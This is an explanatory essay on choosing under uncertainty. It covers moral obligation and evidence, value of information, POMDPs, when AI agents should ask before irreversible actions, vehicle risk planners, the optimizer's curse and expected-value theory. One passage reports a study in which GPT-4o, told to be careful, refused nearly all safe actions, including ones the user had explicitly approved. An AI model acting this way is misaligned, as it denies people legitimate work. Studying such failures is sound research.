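Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, uses Zimmerman's argument against Zimmerman's own view, with the case that Mason later simplified. Harry, a doctor, can leave Renee's tremor untreated or give her treatment F or G. He cannot estimate the probabilities, but he knows the worst possible outcome of each option. Renee might lose the use of a foot if untreated, her left hand if given F, or her right hand if given G. Smith scores these outcomes at −30, −110 and −160. A reliable senior colleague then tells Harry that leaving Renee untreated does not have the highest expectable value, but does not say which treatment does.

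Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still leave her untreated. That doctor would knowingly do wrong by Zimmerman's standard, just as Jill knowingly does wrong by Moore's. Smith doesn't infer that doctors should always minimise the worst possible loss, since someone could invent a similar case against that rule. So Zimmerman's premise about conscientious people can't establish any single standard.

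It is less clear that Harry should be so cautious. In a footnote, Smith gives figures that the colleague might have had in mind: Renee has a 90% chance of losing the use of her foot if untreated, while F carries only a 1% risk to her hand. On these figures, leaving her untreated has an expected value of −24, compared with 7 for F. The obvious thing for Harry to do is ask for the figures, but the case depends on Smith's stipulation that he can't get them.

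Zimmerman nevertheless accepted the verdict and changed his view. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he now counts only the evidence of which agents have "availed" themselves, meaning the justified credences they have actually formed, rather than all the evidence they have. Harry has formed none about the relative risks of F and G, so he may play safe. This brings Zimmerman close to Smith's position, except that he still doesn't count unjustified beliefs.

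The review shows that the change has drawbacks. Suppose the defence has demolished the case against an innocent defendant, but the jurors misjudge the evidence because of unconscious racial bias and convict. It seems obvious that the defendant had a right to be acquitted. On the revised view, however, whether the defendant had that right depends on which option looked best given the jurors' credences, excluding the irrational ones. Similarly, someone who borrows a book and forgets about it may have no duty to return it. Reflection also can no longer reveal what one's duties already were, because new credences create new duties.

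Smith's requirement is hard to meet for people who are too uncertain even to form credences. In *Making Morality Work*, Smith offers them a ranked list of rules, with one much like expected value near the top and one that permits anything at the bottom, and says they should use the highest rule they can. Graham (2019), in a review of the book, asks about agents who are unsure how to rank the rules. Smith gives them further rules for ranking rules, and more rules for ranking those, but grants that someone who was uncertain at every level would get no guidance. Graham suspects there are many such people, because uncertainty tends to grow as questions become more abstract. If even a theory designed to be usable leaves some people without guidance, then showing that some people can't use the evidence-relative standard doesn't refute it.

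The two standards seem best suited to different parts of a decision. At the moment of choice, nobody can do better than act on the beliefs they have, and Smith is right that it would be pointless to tell Linda to do anything else. But the officer formed his beliefs from evidence, and judging how well he handled that evidence requires a standard that doesn't take those beliefs as given.

### Does limited reasoning excuse?

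In Mason's simpler version of Harry's case, Jill has the evidence she needs but can't work out from it which treatment is the cure. She should choose the safe treatment, as she should if nobody had run a trial. Her limited reasoning ability excuses her for not choosing the cure, just as missing evidence would.

Smith treats thinking and research as two ways of investigating, both of which take time that might be better spent. Someone trying to save a toddler from a flooded storm drain needs to know how fast the water is carrying the child, and should use a rough estimate if an accurate one would take too long. Poor reasoning is therefore an excuse when better reasoning was out of reach or not worth the time. If Jill has an hour to spare and a statistician down the corridor, the difficulty of the calculation doesn't excuse her.

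Mason's reasonable person is good enough at estimating probabilities and seeing what matters, though far from perfect. Requiring full rationality would be too demanding, and fully rational agents would never get into some of the situations that real people face. "Good enough" is vague, but the standard still lets us criticise the biased jurors, who presumably could have weighed the evidence properly.

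Excusing someone is still different from approving of their decision. A comment on the lottery essay considers a gambler who turns out to have a cognitive disability. People would blame this gambler less, but buying the tickets would still be a bad decision that nobody should copy.

### When should the agent have found out more?

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when the agent is to blame for it, and most think that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse what the agent does. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of a fitness centre employee who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. Whether the employee is to blame depends on what he did earlier, for instance whether he threw away the instruction booklet without reading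 it. Smith calls this sort of earlier failure a "benighting act". Gideon Rosen holds that people have "procedural epistemic obligations" to take steps to inform themselves. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of checking that nobody is standing behind a car before reversing.

Tracing blame backwards can lead to a regress. If people are to blame only for what they know to be wrong, then the employee is to blame for throwing the booklet away only if he knew that doing so was wrong, and he probably gave it no thought. Zimmerman first used this argument to cast doubt on much ordinary blame. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes a rival view, attributionism, which holds that people are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern, whether or not they realised that they should inquire.

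Whoever is right about blame, we can still ask whether inquiring would have been the better decision. The value of information is the amount by which finding something out first raises the expected value of the agent's best choice. In Jackson's case, a cure scores 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Without further information, Jill's best choice is drug A, at 90. A perfect test would identify the cure, giving her 100 for certain, so the test is worth at most 100 − 90 = 10. If the harm to John from testing, perhaps through pain or delay, would exceed 10, she should skip the test and prescribe A.

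Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that whichever drug is the cure, the test picks it out with probability q. Since B and C were equally likely to begin with, Jill should then have a credence of q that the drug the test picks is the cure. The expected value of prescribing that drug is

q × 100 + (1 − q) × (−100) = 200q − 100

She should act on the test only if this exceeds 90, which means that q must be above 0.95.

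| Accuracy of the test (q) | Expected value of the drug it picks | Jill's best choice after the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0 | Drug A | 0 |
| **90%** | 80 | Drug A | 0 |
| **97%** | 94 | The drug the test picks | 4 |
| **100%** | 100 | The drug the test picks | 10 |

Jill would learn a great deal about the drugs from a test that is 90% accurate, but the test would still be worthless to her because she would prescribe A whatever the result. Information has value in this sense only if it might change what the agent does.

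When an agent has a safe option, a worse possible disaster doesn't give her more reason to investigate. Even if John's death scored −10,000, a perfect test would be worth only 10, because without it Jill would prescribe drug A rather than risk killing him. If drug A didn't exist and leaving John untreated scored 0, the same test would be worth 100. Linda had no safe option. Inspecting the guns would have had no downside for her and would have raised the student's chance of survival from a little over a half to near certainty. That is why her failure to look seems so much worse than a doctor's decision to skip a test and prescribe drug A.

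Theories that base duties on belief have more trouble explaining why anyone should inquire. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, describes Smith's argument about Claire, who must lay off one of two employees. Justice requires her to lay off the one she believes is less productive or, if she has no idea, the one she believes was hired more recently. Investigating would give her a new and weightier duty, but people generally have no reason to take on weightier duties. Someone who could promise to look after either a friend's cat or another friend's goldfish needn't choose the cat just because breaking that promise would be worse.

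Swenson replies that laying off the newer employee only approximates what justice ideally requires, so Claire has a reason to put herself in a position to do better. Lee-Stronach (2020), in *The Problem of Ignorance*, argues that theories of duty can use decision theory's method of measuring the value of information. Expected value avoids the puzzle in Jill's case because the test's value comes only from its possible benefit to John, who might be completely cured. The weight of Jill's later duties doesn't affect that value.

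### Working out afterwards what the agent could have known

Someone who judges another person's decision has to reconstruct later what that person knew and believed. Beliefs leave little evidence, and people who face blame have a motive to misreport theirs. Documents are easier to check, but they show only what the agent received, not what they read or how long they had to think about it.

There may be no single answer to what the agent would have believed after a proper inquiry. In another of Smith's cases, Daria is in a voting booth, having ignored three chances to learn about the candidates. A radio programme would have convinced her to vote for Aviles, a televised debate for Blasi and a newspaper column for Clark. She was obliged to use one of them but didn't have to use more. If her best opportunity, the debate, is the one that counts, she should vote for Blasi. If her last chance to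 do research counts, she should vote for Clark. But she can still stop and think about what she already knows, and that might lead her back to Aviles.

An inquiry could also have changed which options were available. In Smith's example, Alex, the medic on a space station, should have researched antibiotics before take-off. If he had, he would have packed antibiotic A, the most effective one in zero gravity. He packed only B and C, so when the crew fall ill, it is no use telling him to do what a well-informed medic would do, which is to give them A.

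Investigators, including courts deciding whether someone was negligent, can avoid some of these difficulties by judging each decision separately. They can ask whether Daria was right to skip the debate, given what she could expect to learn from it, and then whether she voted sensibly, given what she knew in the booth. They can answer both questions without saying whom a better-informed Daria would have voted for. They still have to estimate how useful the debate looked beforehand, though they may well have watched it by then.

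## How does an autonomous agent choose when its information is incomplete?

Designers can have a robot store its beliefs as numbers and calculate from them what to do. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations well. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the model with a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot sometimes stays put when it tries to move, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but unable to tell which.

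In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world is in one of several possible states, and the agent can't see which. Each action earns a reward that depends on the state, and may change the state. The agent then receives an observation, such as a sign on the wall, that is more likely in some states than in others. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

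The agent keeps a belief state, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states. It would be simpler to remember only the most likely state, but a robot that did this couldn't tell a confident guess from a wild one, so it wouldn't know when to stop and look for a landmark. After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent updates its belief state by Bayes' theorem:

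b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × [Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)] ÷ P(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old credence that the world was in state s, and b′(s′) is the new credence that it is now in state s′. The sum gives the predicted probability that the action led to s′. The agent multiplies this by how likely the observation would be in s′, then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the new credences add up to 1.

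Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it gets there, but the other squares all look the same. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The agent starts out equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so its credences for those squares become 10%, 45% and 45%. After a second move with the same result, they are 10%, 16% and 74%. From square 2 the agent would probably have reached the goal, so not seeing it is evidence that the agent is on square 4.

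To choose an action, the agent works out the expected return of each one, meaning the reward it can expect now plus the rewards it can expect later:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(o | a, b) × V(b′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. V(b′) is the expected return of the best choice from the new belief state, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. Q is still an expected value, but each outcome now includes what the agent will have learned and how it will use that knowledge.

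### The tiger problem

The best-known example has two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time. At first the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening one has an expected value of (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45.

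If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, its credence that the tiger is there rises to 0.85. If it listens again and hears the same thing, its credence rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970, by Bayes' theorem.

| Reports, all pointing left | Credence that the tiger is on the left | Expected value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.85 | 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −6.5 |
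| **2** | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| **3** | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After one report the agent is probably right about the tiger, but it still shouldn't open a door. After two that agree, opening is worth 6.7, but listening again is worth about 7.8, counting the penalty for listening and both possible results. The third report has an 83% chance of agreeing, which would raise the value of opening to 9.4. If it disagrees, it cancels one of the earlier reports, so the agent is again 85% sure and should keep listening. After three agreeing reports, listening again is worth about 8.6, less than the 9.4 from opening. In a game played once, the agent should therefore open a door when it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other.

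An agent that follows this rule still opens the tiger's door about once in 180 games. Its decision is sound in those games too, because it had the same evidence as in the others and no better option. An agent that opens a door after a single report makes an unsound decision every time, even though it wins the prize 85% of the time.

In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solved, the game restarts after the agent opens a door, so extra listening delays the next prize as well as subtracting 1 from the reward. The agent should therefore open a door at a lead of two. Over many games, this earns about 1.08 per step, while waiting for a lead of three earns about 0.98.

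An agent can follow the resulting rule by keeping a tally of reports. It makes the same choices as an agent that updates its credences, so it meets the criterion of expected value without calculating expected values. Finding such a rule is much harder than following it. With three actions and two possible reports, there are 27 plans for two steps and more than 14 million for four. Most of these are never the best plan, and Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm avoids examining many of them, but designers usually have to settle for approximate solutions to large problems.

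The calculation also depends on the agent's model of its own senses. Suppose the agent assumes that its hearing is 85% accurate when it is actually 65% accurate. After three agreeing reports, it has a credence of 0.995 that the tiger is behind the other door, but the tiger is behind the door it is about to open in roughly one such game in seven, so opening that door has an expected value of about −4.9. The belief-relative and evidence-relative standards agree when the model is correct, because the agent's credences then match what its evidence supports. The standards disagree in this example, and the fault lies with whoever specified the model, or with the agent if it had a chance to test its hearing and didn't.

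### Asking, waiting and declining to act

A POMDP treats gathering information like any other action. Asking a question can also delay a robot, and driving forward can also give it information, such as that the road is a dead end. Waiting and doing nothing are actions too, each with its own expected return. If the agent in the tiger problem could walk away for a reward of 0, it should still stay and listen, because playing well has an expected return of about 5.2. If listening had a reward of −3 instead of −1, the agent should leave immediately.

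An agent needs more confidence before taking an irreversible action because it can't correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose a software assistant is 95% sure that its user wants an old database deleted. Deleting it scores 10 if the user does want this. If the user doesn't, deleting it scores −5 when there is a backup to restore and −100 when there isn't. Doing nothing scores 0. Asking first settles what the user wants but subtracts 1 from the score.

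| | With a backup | Without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| **Delete now** | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 |
| **Ask first** | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 |
| **Confidence needed to delete without asking** | 80% | 99% |
| **Confidence needed if there is nobody to ask** | 33% | 91% |

An agent should ask before acting when the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would cause, outweighs the inconvenience of asking. For example, an assistant should delete a database if there is a backup but ask first if there isn't, even if it is equally confident in both cases.

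Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied this reasoning to agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Many such agents ask a question whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, whatever is at stake. Dong and colleagues instead had the model assign probabilities to what the user might want, simulate possible answers to each question, and ask only if the expected improvement exceeded the penalty for asking. They tested this on shopping, flight booking, and guessing games in which a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

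The agent looks only one question ahead to keep the calculation manageable. This can fail when no single answer is enough to change the decision. In the tiger problem with the option of walking away, one report never justifies opening a door, so the first report seems worthless. An agent that looked only one step ahead would leave immediately and give up a game with an expected value of 5.2.

The agent also has to choose where to get the missing information. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes that an agent should question the user when the goal is unclear, and check the facts itself when the goal is clear but the situation isn't. Timing matters too, because an answer that arrives after the deletion is no use to the assistant. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) weighs the disruption of asking a question in the middle of a long task against the benefit of knowing more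 before acting.

Researchers call it abstention when an agent holds back from an important action it isn't justified in taking, for example by refusing or asking. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), abstaining is harder for an agent than for a program that only answers questions, because the reason to stop may appear only after the agent has started using its tools. By then it may already have done something irreversible.

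Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested seven language models as agents managing staff records and computer systems. In 120 simulated hazardous cases, the agent lacked some information, confirmation or authority that it needed. In another 24 safe cases, it had everything it needed. Without special instructions, GPT-4o held back in 53% of the hazardous cases and completed 79% of the safe ones. When told to be careful, it held back in 83% of the hazardous cases but completed only 4% of the safe ones. It became too cautious to carry out even actions that the user had explicitly approved.

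A check by software outside the model worked better. Before each action, the software checked that the agent had the required details, could confirm the state of the system, and had the user's approval for any major commitment. If something was missing, the agent asked for it, made one limited check or handed the decision to a person. GPT-4o then held back in 90% of the hazardous cases and completed 92% of the safe ones. The other models held back about as often and completed between 75% and 92% of the safe cases. With only 24 safe cases, each one changes the score by about four percentage points, so the differences between models may not be meaningful. GPT-4o's improvement from 4% to 92% is too large for the small sample to explain.

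Fixed checks like these don't weigh each case by expected value, so they will sometimes stop an agent that should have gone ahead. They can still be the better policy if the agent's probability estimates are unreliable. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the organisation using the agent to decide in advance which actions need approval, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and outsiders can manipulate it.

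### Weighing collisions by the harm they would do

A self-driving car can't hand every doubtful decision to a person. If it accepted no risk at all, it would never move, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore designed a planner that calculates risk as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do.

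At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the car. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability of each possible collision. It scores harm from 0 to 1 using a formula that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to American crash records. Risk is probability times harm, so a path with a 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.05 has a risk of 0.001, while a path with a 0.5% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6 has a higher risk of 0.003.

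Harm depends on mass, speed, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit, and it differs for each party. If a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist weighing 90 kg with the bicycle collide at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change of about 9.4 metres per second in the cyclist's speed and only 0.6 in the car's. The planner ignores age, gender and damage to property.

The planner first rules out any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other is available. This might keep the car behind a group of cyclists when overtaking would be faster. The planner then weighs risk against speed and comfort. Its risk score includes the average risk to everyone, which is an expected value, and adds penalties for unequal risks and for the worst possible harm, however unlikely. The score gives somewhat less weight to risks that fall on the people responsible for creating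 them. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum risk for society to decide.

The ethical planner was compared with a selfish version, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The highest risks to the car were similar under both planners, but the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical one. The harm in the simulated crashes mostly fitted this pattern, though there were few crashes.

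Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may have its next move planned exactly, but the other driver doesn't know what that move is. Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that also estimates how uncertain others are about the car's movements. In 683 simulated scenarios, a version that balanced everyone's risks accepted 7% to 9% more risk to itself than a selfish version, and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8% to 22%. These risks are still the car's estimates, since it has no access to what other drivers believe. The other vehicles in the simulation also didn't react to the car, whereas real drivers would.

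### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

A planner that compares many paths and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk will, on average, underestimate the risk it is taking. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this kind of error occurs whenever someone picks the best of several uncertain estimates and takes it at face value. It occurs even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, because a path is more likely to be chosen if its risk is underestimated.

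Suppose three options are all really worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so an agent that picks that option and trusts its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook cited in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Considering more options makes the problem worse unless the estimates also become more accurate.

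The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that if the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time.

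In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is that the chosen option's estimate is too optimistic, not that the decision is bad. If the three estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. People whose results keep falling short of their forecasts may therefore have been choosing well.

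When some estimates are less reliable than others, however, the curse can also lead to the wrong choice. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines an evaluator ranking charitable programmes by the lives they save per million dollars. The true values are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 100. Half the programmes have good evidence, with a typical error of 50, and half are speculative, with a typical error of 200. In simulations with thirty programmes, the one with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and the best of those with good evidence would usually have been better. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

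Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, which is what the agent would have expected before making the estimate:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

For a well-tested programme, α is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. With a prior of 0, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For a speculative programme, α is 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2, so an estimate of 600 becomes 120. The speculative programme would need an estimate of 1,000 to match the well-tested one. In titotal's simulations, this adjustment removed the average disappointment and saved more lives than any of the other strategies.

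If the prior and the error sizes are correct, the adjusted figures in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* are expected values given everything the agent knows, including how unreliable each estimate is. Picking the highest one therefore introduces no further bias, although one reader of the paper objected that the adjusted figures are only new estimates, so the same problem must come back. The optimizer's curse affects agents that mistake raw estimates for expected values, so it is not an objection to choosing by expected value.

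In practice, nobody knows the prior and the error sizes exactly. An evaluator sees only estimates of past programmes' values, never the true values, and so can't easily separate real differences from errors. If estimates of similar programmes share the same errors, the curse is weaker, and an evaluator who treats the errors as independent will shrink the estimates too much. Partly for these reasons, GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities, makes no explicit correction for the curse. It does discount weak evidence. For instance, it multiplies the measured benefit of treating children for worms by 0.13, because the measurement rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal doubts that this is enough, since GiveWell seems to judge each programme separately and so makes no allowance for having chosen those with the highest estimates.

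## Why should value be weighted by probability in a choice made only once?

Even when every estimate is correct, an expected value is an average over possible outcomes, most of which will never happen. The doctor's procedure B causes two minutes of pain on average, but each patient has either none or twenty minutes. A patient who will have the procedure only once could fairly ask why the average should matter.

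### The long run

One answer is that choosing by expected value leads to good results over many choices. This relies on the law of large numbers, a theorem about repeated gambles whose results don't affect one another. As the number of repetitions grows, the probability that the average result will be near the expected value approaches 1.

Ten patients who have procedure B will suffer more pain in total than ten who have A only if at least six of the B patients are unlucky. The probability of that is about one in 7,000. For a single patient, the probability that B turns out worse than A is one in ten. The hospital therefore has an excellent reason to prefer B, but that reason depends on treating many patients and doesn't apply to a patient who has the procedure only once.

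The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* raises several objections to the long-run argument. People choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and the options and odds differ each time. Results also affect one another. A patient who is still ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay ill after the next, because resistant bacteria may have spread. And ten prizes of a million dollars aren't worth ten times as much to the winner as one.

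A defender of expected value can reply that a lifetime contains thousands of different gambles, and that the law of large numbers also covers mixed series if the gambles are independent and the total doesn't depend mostly on a few of them. This is a good reason to use expected value for small recurring decisions, such as whether to insure a phone. It doesn't justify using expected value to decide on a dangerous operation, because later gains can't make up for dying in surgery.

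A deeper problem is that, under the law of large numbers, a good average is very probable but not certain, and a lifetime of choices also happens only once. Anyone who doubts that probabilities should govern a single choice can raise the same doubt about the whole series.

### What the theorems prove

Decision theorists now rely more on an argument that doesn't mention repetition. It starts from axioms, which here are rules for having consistent preferences, and proves that anyone who obeys them prefers options with higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the most influential early version in 1944. It concerns lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives four axioms:

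- Completeness: given any two lotteries, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: a person who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble that gives X or else Z to one that gives Y or else Z at the same odds.

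Continuity explains how utilities are assigned. Suppose Jill thinks that partly relieving John's skin complaint is as good as a 95% chance of curing him with a 5% risk of killing him. If death scores 0 and a cure scores 1, partial relief must score 0.95. The earlier scores of −100, 100 and 90 represent the same preference on a different scale, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can represent the same temperature.

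On this account, Jill's scores summarise how she ranks risks; she doesn't start with them and then decide to average them. The theorem guarantees that if her preferences obey the axioms, one set of scores will fit them all. This answers the patient better than appealing to the long run does, because preferences about a choice made only once can still be consistent or inconsistent.

Leonard Savage (1954) did not assume that probabilities are known. He considered acts whose results depend on how the world is, such as cracking one more egg into an omelette when the egg may be rotten. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same result unless a certain event happens, a person's preference between them should depend only on their results if it does. Savage inferred a person's probabilities from their choices between bets. Someone who would rather bet on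 rain than on snow for the same prize thinks rain more likely. He proved that if a person's preferences obey his axioms, they rank acts by expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities and one set of utilities apart from the choice of scale.

The theorems don't prove that a rational person must obey the axioms. Someone torn between the army and the priesthood may still be torn after the army offers slightly higher pay. If the two careers had been exactly equal to him, the raise would have made him prefer the army. Completeness requires him to prefer one career or rank them equally, so it seems too strong. The philosopher Warren Quinn gave a counterexample to transitivity, in which a man wears a device that gives electric shocks and has a dial with a thousand settings. He receives $10,000 each time he turns the dial up by one setting, and he can never turn it down. He can't feel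 the difference between one setting and the next, so he prefers each step to stopping, but the last setting is agony and he would much rather be back at zero.

Savage's theorem also requires a person to have preferences about acts that nobody could perform, such as one that brings total bliss to everyone even if a meteor has wiped out humanity. Preferences that fit expected utility can also be described as those of someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who maximises something other than expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes being describable as an expected utility maximiser from really being one.

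The theorems also don't determine what to value. A rescuer could obey every axiom while thinking that saving nine miners is only twice as good as saving one, rather than nine times as good.

### A choice on which the rules disagree

Suppose a patient must choose among three treatments, and each extra year of life counts as one unit of utility. The last three columns of the table show each treatment's score under three rules.

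| | Years gained (50% chance of each) | Expected value | Risk-weighted value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious treatment** | 4 or 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| **Moderate treatment** | 3 or 8 | 5.5 | **4.25** | 3 |
| **Bold treatment** | 0 or 14 | **7** | 3.5 | 0 |

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignores probabilities. It favours the cautious treatment, and would do so even if the moderate treatment had a 99% chance of giving eight years. This may be defensible for someone who has no idea of the odds, but it is hard to defend once they are known.

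The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a less extreme rule that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. It starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of the probability as the weight. The moderate treatment then scores 3 + 0.5² × (8 − 3) = 4.25, and the bold one scores 0 + 0.5² × 14 = 3.5.

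Someone who picks the moderate treatment needn't reject expected utility. If the patient values each additional year less than the one before, so that utility is the square root of the years gained, the moderate treatment also has the highest expected utility. Only several choices taken together can distinguish the two theories.

Suppose a scan tomorrow has a 50% chance of showing that the disease is mild, in which case the patient will gain 14 years whatever the treatment. If the patient must choose today, the bold treatment gives a 75% chance of 14 years and scores 0.75² × 14 = 7.9, while the moderate one scores 3 + 0.75² × 5 + 0.5² × 6 = 7.3. So the patient plans to take the bold treatment if the disease is severe. But if the scan then shows that the disease is severe, the scores return to those in the table, and the patient prefers the moderate treatment.

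This breaks the sure-thing principle, since the treatments differ only if the disease is severe. It also means that, judged today, the patient would do better to commit to a treatment before seeing the scan. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that anyone who departs from expected utility is either inconsistent over time in a similar way or cares about something besides consequences. Defenders of other rules can answer that a sensible person makes a plan and keeps to it, or that some inconsistency is acceptable for the sake of caution.

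A further problem is whose attitude to risk should guide a choice made for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that can either reduce air pollution, which would add six months to the average life, or prevent fatal traffic accidents, which would add three months. Cleaner air benefits people fairly evenly, whereas road deaths are rare and catastrophic, so very cautious citizens might prefer safer roads despite the smaller average gain. Buchak argues that the choice should reflect the risk attitudes of the people it affects. Luc Bovens thinks that someone choosing for a patient may reasonably be more cautious than the patient would be.

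### Does one rule fit every choice?

Each of these rules ranks options by a single quantity. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer, 2019) uses puzzles in which a person's choice is itself evidence about the situation to argue that no one quantity determines what is rational in every case.

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put in the million if, and only if, it predicted that the player would take only the opaque box. Players who do so usually get the million, so taking one box has the higher expected value if the calculation uses the probability of each situation given the player's choice. But taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque one contains, so it has the higher expected value if the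 calculation treats the contents as already settled. Spencer accepts that the player should take both.

The second method also has a problem. In one case, a player can take an envelope containing $40, box A or box B, and the boxes contain $100 between them. If a predictor expected the player to take one of the boxes, the other box holds the full $100. If it expected the player to take the envelope, each box holds $50. Whatever the player believes about the contents, the expected values of A and B add up to $100, so at least one is higher than $40 and the method recommends a box. Yet anyone who takes a box will almost certainly find it empty, and Spencer thinks the player should take the envelope.

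A more elaborate puzzle counts against other rules too. A player points at a white or a black box, one of which holds $100, and gets whatever is inside. Pointing with the right hand earns an extra $5. But a predictor tries to put the money in the box the player won't choose, and is right 90% of the time when the player uses the right hand and only 50% of the time when the player uses the left. The left hand earns about $50 on average and the right about $15, so the left seems better. But if the player can point only at the white box, the right hand earns $5 more whatever the box contains, so the right seems better. A rule that scores each option without regard to the alternatives can't give both answers, and nearly all the proposed rules work that way.

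Spencer concludes that the quantity to maximise varies from one occasion to another, and is always the best one that can guide the agent at the time. People who don't share these intuitions can keep a single rule, and many do. The puzzles also depend on a predictor. When Jill prescribes a drug, her choice gives her no evidence about which one is poison, so both ways of calculating expected value favour drug A.

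### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Maximizing expected value can also lead to strange choices when there is no predictor. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) retells Nick Bostrom's story of a mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. Pascal is almost sure that this is a lie. But if he thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that it is true, the offer has an expected value of 1,000 happy days, which is surely worth a wallet. If he thinks the chance is lower, the mugger can promise enough extra days to make up for it.

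The St Petersburg game raises the same problem. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, winning $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds a dollar to the expected winnings (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …), so the total is infinite, although three games in four pay $4 or less. Daniel Bernoulli observed that extra money is worth less to the rich, which can make the game's expected utility finite. The philosopher Bradley Monton replaces the money with days of life. Someone with 1,000 days left stakes 999 of them on a version of the game limited to 999 tosses, which pays 999 days on average. The bet looks fair, but the gambler has a seven-in-eight chance of being left with fewer than ten days.

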